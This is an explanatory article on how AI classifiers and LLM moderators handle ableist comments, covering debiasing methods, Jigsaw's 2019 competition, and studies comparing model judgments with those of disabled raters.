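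Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Ignorance is not Bliss*, asked 23 disabled social media users how they would want an AI filter for ableist comments to work. After short interviews, the participants discussed several designs in eight focus groups. The filters would change only what the person using them saw, and the comments would stay visible to everyone else.

Most participants wanted to choose which types of abuse to filter, such as accusations of faking a disability, instead of using a single setting for ableism. Most also preferred a warning they could click through to read the comment. Some said they needed to see threats for their own safety, and creators wanted to know what people were saying about them. Many disliked a design in which AI reworded insults more politely, and some found it patronizing.

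Many participants doubted that AI could recognize ableism. They expected it to hide historical texts, accounts of abuse that quoted the abuser, and words like "cripple" that some disabled people use for themselves. One worried about friends who call themselves "hearing impaired", a term that many deaf people reject. Participants were predicting how imagined tools would behave, so their answers are better evidence of what users fear than of how often such mistakes happen.

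One woman faced the same choice with a simple word filter. Spammers kept recommending herbal cures under a post about her chronic illness, so she blocked the word "herbal". She then worried that she would miss genuine comments about herbal tea.

Researchers have since worked with disabled people to design protections against harassment in social spaces in virtual reality (*Safety vs. Social Image*, 2026).

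A personal filter doesn't change what other people see, and some participants in the 2025 study wanted platforms to act for everyone. One asked why ableism should be an exception when platforms automatically delete other hate speech. Neogi (2025), in *Why Content Moderation Must Account for Disability*, likewise argues that platforms often fail to treat ableism as hate speech. She describes a case in which India's Supreme Court told the government to issue guidelines on online content after a complaint about comedians' remarks on people with spinal muscular atrophy. Neogi doubts that guidelines will do much against ableist memes. Guidelines could also lead to more wrongful removals if platforms enforce them with classifiers that react to the names of disabilities.

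## What reduces the effect, and how LLM moderators compare

Developers can reduce the effect of a disability term by changing how they train the classifier. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers hid identity terms from classifiers, trained them to give similar scores to sentences that differed only in those terms, and optimized them to perform well for every group. These methods supplemented the harmless examples that Jigsaw was adding to its training data. The methods worked best for terms and groups listed in advance, and the lists included few disabilities.

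Large language models (LLMs) are now replacing tools that only return a score. They can follow a written policy and take the conversation into account. In tests published in 2024 and 2025, large commercial models came fairly close to disabled people's judgments, but small open models often flagged what autistic people wrote about themselves.

### Masking identity terms

Masking replaces every identity term on a list with the same placeholder before the classifier scores the comment. "I am a deaf person" and "I am a Muslim person" both become "I am a [group] person", so they get the same score. Garg and colleagues tested masking in 2018 with classifiers trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments.

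Masking made the scores equal but not low. "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.61, while "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.61, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged both. The placeholder stood for many terms, including some that appear mostly in abuse, and scored 0.54 by itself. Masking could also raise the score of a disability term that had previously scored low, by pooling it with terms for groups that attract more abuse.

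Masking also hides the words that make some comments abusive. Suppose one football fan writes "He plays like a disabled man" and another writes "He plays like a Brazilian man". The first is an insult and the second is probably a compliment. If both words are on the list, the classifier receives "He plays like a [group] man" for both comments. It gives them the same score, so it either misses the insult or flags the compliment. Leaving slurs off the list doesn't solve this, because "disabled", "deaf" and "autistic" are ordinary words that people also use as insults.

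Masking a disability term can leave other words that reveal the subject. If a classifier has learned to associate "wheelchair" with abuse, masking "disabled" won't stop "wheelchair" from raising the toxicity score of a comment about "my [group] son and his wheelchair".

### Training matched sentences to score alike

A less drastic method leaves the words in place but penalizes the classifier during training when matched sentences get different scores. Garg and colleagues called it counterfactual logit pairing. For each training comment *x*, the software makes a copy *x*′ with a different identity term. Training then minimizes

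prediction error + λ × |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)|,

added up over all the comments. Here *g* is the classifier's raw output, or logit, before the software converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The number λ sets how much equal treatment counts relative to accuracy. A score of 0.98 corresponds to a logit of about 3.9, and 0.02 to about −3.9. The original scores for the sentences about gay and straight people would therefore add 7.8 to the total if λ is 1, and 39 if λ is 5. Moving the two scores closer together reduces this penalty.

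A simpler alternative is to add the copies to the training data with the same label as the original comment, without penalizing unequal scores.

The table compares the methods on harmless forum comments of at most ten words. The gap is the average difference between a comment's score and its score when another identity term replaces the original one. Garg and colleagues used 35 terms in training and held back others for testing.

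| Method | Gap, terms used in training | Gap, held-back terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Added copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weak penalty (λ = 0.05) | 0.071 | 0.078 | – | – |
| Strong penalty (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The strong penalty nearly eliminated the gap for the terms used in training and gave both example sentences low scores. Adding copies made little difference on real comments and widened the gap on harmless templates from 0.18 to 0.23.

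No method helped much with terms it had not covered in training. The training terms came from Dixon and colleagues' list, which includes only three for disability. A classifier trained with this list would probably still score comments containing "autistic" or "schizophrenia" much as before.

All the classifiers ranked ordinary comments about equally well, with an AUC of 0.96. At a threshold of 0.5, however, those with smaller gaps passed more of the harmless comments that mentioned a group but caught fewer of the toxic ones. The strong penalty caused the classifier to miss 83 toxic comments it would otherwise have caught, and to catch 20 it would otherwise have missed.

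Garg and colleagues applied the penalty only to harmless comments, so that insults could still get different scores depending on the group. But the gap on toxic comments fell anyway, from 0.24 to 0.03, because training had made the classifier's internal representations of the terms nearly interchangeable. The weak penalty was a better compromise, halving the gap on harmless comments and making the error rates for different groups slightly more alike.

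In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) later tried to extend the lists by finding pairs of identity terms automatically, using numerical representations that place related words close together. They replaced, masked or swapped these terms in the training data and reported fairer scores on two tasks. Such a list could include many more disability terms, but it would not help a classifier distinguish the football insult from the compliment.

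### Jigsaw's 2019 competition

In 2019, Jigsaw held a public competition that rewarded classifiers for performing well on comments about each group and let competitors choose their methods. More than 3,000 teams took part, according to slides from a Jigsaw talk published by Data Council, a data conference. They worked with about two million comments from Civil Comments, and the winners used BERT models.

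The competition score combined the overall AUC with the three measures devised by Borkan and colleagues, which show whether a classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments when a group is involved. For each measure, the organizers combined the results for nine groups using a power mean with an exponent of −5, as *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) explains:

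combined result = [(1/9) × Σ *m*ₛ⁻⁵]^(−1/5),

where *m*ₛ is the result for group *s*. This formula gives extra weight to the worst results. Suppose a classifier gets 0.95 for eight groups and 0.75 for comments about mental illness. The ordinary average is 0.93, but the power mean is 0.91. Raising the mental illness result by 0.05 would add about 0.015 to the power mean, while the same improvement for any other group would add less than 0.004. A team would therefore gain about four times as much by working on comments about mental illness.

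But this incentive applied only to the nine groups, and mental illness was the only disability category among them. A classifier could flag every harmless comment about deafness and barely lower its competition score. This may help explain why the "unbiased" version of Toxic-BERT, whose developers used the competition data, still gave higher scores to sentences with "deaf" and "autistic".

Another limitation of the competition data is that people labeled replies without seeing the comments they answered, according to TensorFlow's description of the dataset. Without that context, "You people always say that" could be a jibe at a disabled writer or a complaint about politicians. A classifier had to reproduce these labels to do well.

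*MAFIA* (2024), a later paper that used the competition data, describes a method that adds small trainable modules, called adapters, to a language model. The resulting classifier got better at separating toxic from harmless comments about mental illness, although the researchers had not specifically tried to reduce bias against people with mental illness. It also improved by 2 to 4 percent on this task for five groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation. Some improvements can therefore carry over to groups that developers did not target, but this is weak evidence about deafness or autism.

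### Why disability is hard to balance

The Civil Comments data contains about eleven times as many comments about women as about mental illness, and fewer than 100 in each of the other three disability categories. If a category has 90 comments and 15 percent are toxic, missing one more toxic comment raises the false negative rate by about 7 percentage points, so a developer can hardly tell whether a change has helped.

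Disability also covers conditions that people discuss in very different words. Training on more harmless comments about depression would teach a classifier little about dwarfism. Some of the words have other meanings, so a search for harmless text containing "blind" might return articles about blind dates and blind trusts. Adding these articles to the training data would lower the word's score, but they don't resemble a comment in which someone describes losing their sight.

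Developers could ask an LLM to write the missing examples, but disabled people would need to check them. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) had GPT-4o write short stories about disabled people at work or completing a task. For each of seven disability groups, they obtained a story that at least two of three readers from that group considered ableist. One described a blind woman's "sense of accomplishment" at making coffee. If developers labeled such stories harmless, a classifier trained on them would learn to let condescension through.

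### How an LLM moderator uses a policy and a conversation

A site usually cannot retrain a classifier it rents, but it can change the instructions it gives an LLM moderator. It might tell the model to remove comments that demean people for a disability, but to allow comments in which people describe themselves, quote abuse to criticize it, or use reclaimed words for themselves. The site can also send the model the earlier comments along with the new one.

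The next table shows how this could work with some invented comments.

| Comment | Context | Decision under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| "We cripples have to stick together" | The writer and her friend have both mentioned their wheelchairs | Publish |
| "We cripples have to stick together" | A stranger is mocking a disabled woman's photograph | Remove |
| "He said people like my son belong in an institution" | A mother is describing an argument on a bus | Publish |
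| "People like your son belong in an institution" | A reader is replying to the mother | Remove |

Unlike Perspective, an LLM moderator can treat the first two comments differently, but only if the conversation contains the relevant information. Many disabled people don't mention their disability before using a reclaimed word, and a troll can falsely claim to be disabled. A policy that relied on such statements would pressure people to disclose private medical information.

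A more detailed policy does not always produce better decisions. When Smith and colleagues gave GPT-4o curated material on ableism, its annotations were often "inconsistent and overly critical". They got more coherent results with two short prompts, one asking about each sentence and the other about the whole story. They did not test comment moderation, but a site that pastes a long style guide into its policy could have the same problem.

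A commercial LLM can also change without the site's knowledge. In their 2026 review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues say that any successor should document and version its design decisions and accept the context needed to judge a text. An LLM can accept that context even if its design decisions are not documented and versioned.

Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are LLMs trained specifically to classify content. In the template test by Proebsting and colleagues, Llama Guard over-flagged disability less than average, but the test covered only three disability terms and did not include ShieldGemma.

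### LLMs compared with disabled raters

In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) compared the judgments of AI tools with those of 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people. They collected 200 comments, mostly from Twitter and Reddit, and classed 175 as ableist. The other 25 were unrelated to disability or described personal experiences, such as being unable to wear a mask because of a heart condition.

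People rated each comment from 1 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism. Four LLMs did the same, and the researchers averaged the LLMs' ratings over 20 trials. Three commercial classifiers gave only toxicity scores. The table shows the average ratings.

| Rater | Toxicity, ableist comments | Toxicity, other comments | Ableism, ableist comments | Ableism, other comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
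| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 2.97 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 1.92 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 2.53 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 3.06 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| OpenAI moderation | 4.03 | 2.21 | – | – |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 3.39 | 1.34 | – | – |
| Perspective | 3.34 | 1.90 | – | – |

The classifiers' ratings appear to be their usual scores converted to a 1-to-10 scale, so Perspective's 3.34 would correspond to a toxicity score of about 0.26. The paper's text gives the classifiers' average for ableist comments as 2.46, which doesn't match the table. Either way, the classifiers rated these comments much lower than disabled people did.

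The LLMs came closer, but most still underestimated the toxicity of insults phrased as compliments. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average score of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80.

Whether the LLMs over-flagged comments depended on whether the researchers asked about toxicity or ableism. On the 25 other comments, the LLMs' toxicity ratings did not differ significantly from those of disabled people, but Claude and Llama gave significantly higher ableism ratings than disabled people did. One comment, written in capitals, said that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still affects them. Disabled raters gave it 1.33 for ableism, while Llama gave it 6.0 and Claude 6.6. A site that told either model to remove ableist comments might also remove comments that object to ableism.

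A model that gives high ratings overall can still be useful if the site sets a suitable threshold. GPT-4's average ableism rating was 5.1 points higher for ableist comments than for the others, slightly more than the 4.9-point difference for disabled raters. The difference was 4.6 for Claude, 4.1 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemini.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the LLMs, because the human raters received definitions of toxicity and ableism and the LLMs did not. Also, 25 comments are too few to estimate how often an LLM would flag harmless remarks about disability, especially since some of the comments weren't about disability.

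LLM moderators can also explain their judgments, which Perspective could not. Phutane and colleagues asked another 40 disabled people to assess the LLMs' explanations, and many found them vague, clinical or condescending. For example, Gemini called a prayer for someone's wheelchair to disappear "extremely malicious", but one participant thought people who say this may not realize that some wheelchair users will always need one. A warning based on Gemini's explanation could offend a well-meaning writer without teaching them anything.

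### What autistic people write about themselves

Discussions among autistic people are a harder test, because they often contain words that would be insulting elsewhere. *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit, with neighboring sentences for context. Nine students, at least three of them neurodivergent, received training on prejudice against autistic people. Three students labeled each sentence, and by majority vote about 10 percent were ableist.

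The researchers gave the sentences and their context to versions of Gemma 2, Mistral, Llama 3 and DeepSeek with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are much smaller than leading commercial models. They measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. DeepSeek scored highest, at only 0.11.

DeepSeek had F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.59, depending on the question's wording, and the other models scored between 0.09 and 0.34. These figures are probably averages of the F1 scores for ableist and harmless sentences, since an F1 of 0.58 on the ableist sentences alone would not fit such a low kappa. If so, a model that flagged every sentence would get about 0.09, the score Llama 3 got when asked whether a sentence was "ableist toward people with autism". Asking whether it was "anti-autistic" raised Llama 3's score to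 0.15. Adding definitions and examples from the students' training helped some models a little but made DeepSeek slightly worse.

The errors included many harmless comments by autistic people. Rizvi and colleagues examined sentences on which the students agreed with one another but the models disagreed with them. Llama 3 flagged 42 sentences that no student considered ableist, and 29 of these came from discussions within the autistic community. Each of the other models flagged at least 74 percent of the same 42. In one sentence, the writer said that the organization Autism Speaks views autistic people as broken. The next sentence, "Being autistic is not horrible", showed that the writer disagreed. The researchers chose these examples because the models had failed on them, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

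Additional training worked better than changing the prompt. After training on four-fifths of the sentences, BERT's F1 on the remaining fifth rose from 0.43 to 0.90, but that fifth would include only about 48 ableist sentences. The paper is also inconsistent about the remaining errors, with fewer false positives attributed to the training in one place and a warning about a high false positive rate in another.

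Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (*Beyond Keywords*, 2025) compared the same four models with two autistic graduate students, using 283 sentences on which the students fully agreed. The models often flagged "aspie" and "autie", which some autistic people use for themselves, even when the writer was clearly doing so. Yet they passed sentences describing autism as a deficit or an illness, which the students considered ableist. The models kept doing this even when the prompt included 58 such sentences labeled "ableist".

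The team also told the models to answer as an autistic person or as someone very accepting of autistic people, but this did not substantially improve agreement with human judgments. In a sample of 100 explanations, the label or the reasoning changed between runs for 20 percent of the sentences. For example, DeepSeek at first did not flag a question about practicing magic while autistic, but later flagged it for suggesting that this could be difficult.

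The prompt asked for explanations of under five words, which left these models little room to reason about the context. Larger models that reason at length before answering might do much better. The four current Chinese LLMs that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 made few mistakes on HateCheck, even though it includes quoted insults and reclaimed slurs. But HateCheck's sentences are short and clear, with no surrounding conversation. The AUTALIC sentences and labels are public, so researchers could use them to check whether current models still flag autistic people's descriptions of themselves.

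Such a test would mainly apply to American English. According to the dataset's guidelines, reproduced in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), the labels reflect usage in the United States and may not suit other countries or platforms.

### Who should label the comments

Whether a tool has made a mistake depends on whose judgment counts as correct. Disabled people know from experience how remarks about their disability come across. In the study by Phutane and colleagues, disabled participants rated ableist comments about one point higher for both toxicity and ableism than non-disabled participants did. A classifier trained only on non-disabled people's labels would therefore tend to underestimate this abuse.

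On the non-ableist comments, however, the two groups gave almost the same ratings. This suggests that recruiting disabled raters would reduce under-flagging more than over-flagging, though 25 comments are too few to confirm this. Disabled raters may make more difference on reclaimed words and on frank descriptions of symptoms, which outsiders might find shocking.

Disabled people also disagree with one another about which language is ableist. Smith and colleagues asked 110 people with disability-related training to mark ableist language in a story about someone who shared their disability. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.18 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.40 for the one about intellectual or learning disabilities. In a second study, 33 percent of participants considered the sentence about the blind woman's "sense of accomplishment" ableist.

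Agreement among the AUTALIC students had a kappa of 0.25. Of 100 sentences that strongly divided them, 48 contained medical terms or stereotypes. In other cases the students needed more context, such as whether someone who used the label "high-functioning" was autistic. Students who finished soon after the training agreed more with the others, so some of the agreement may reflect recent instruction more than shared experience.

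With this much disagreement, the rule for combining labels can affect a classifier as much as the choice of raters. Under the AUTALIC majority rule, 242 sentences counted as ableist. The students applied the label 1,023 times in total, so between 539 and 781 sentences got it from at least one of them. If one vote were enough, the number of ableist sentences would more than double, and a classifier trained on those labels would probably flag many more comments. Smith and colleagues used a similarly inclusive rule, keeping any phrase that at least two people had marked for a similar reason.

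Even on a panel of only disabled raters, people with the disability a comment discusses can be a minority. In the study by Phutane and colleagues, about a quarter of the disabled participants were autistic and 15 percent were deaf or hard of hearing, so most ratings of a comment about deafness probably came from hearing people. Developers could recruit raters with the relevant disability, as Smith and colleagues did, and publish each rater's label, as the AUTALIC team did. A site could then send comments that autistic raters disagree about to a human moderator instead of removing them automatically.

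Smith and colleagues also tested whether an LLM could do some of this work. Just over 100 disabled people compared GPT-4o's annotations of the stories with a set based on the earlier participants' answers, believing that both came from AI. They agreed with the two sets about equally often, but 44 percent preferred GPT-4o's overall and 23 percent preferred the human set. Many liked GPT-4o's clear, consistent style, though they also valued the emotional depth of the human annotations. GPT-4o had written first drafts of the explanations and corrections in the human set, which the researchers then edited, so the test did not purely compare people with AI. The participants were also judging advice to a writer, where a neutral tone matters more than in a decision to publish or remove a comment.
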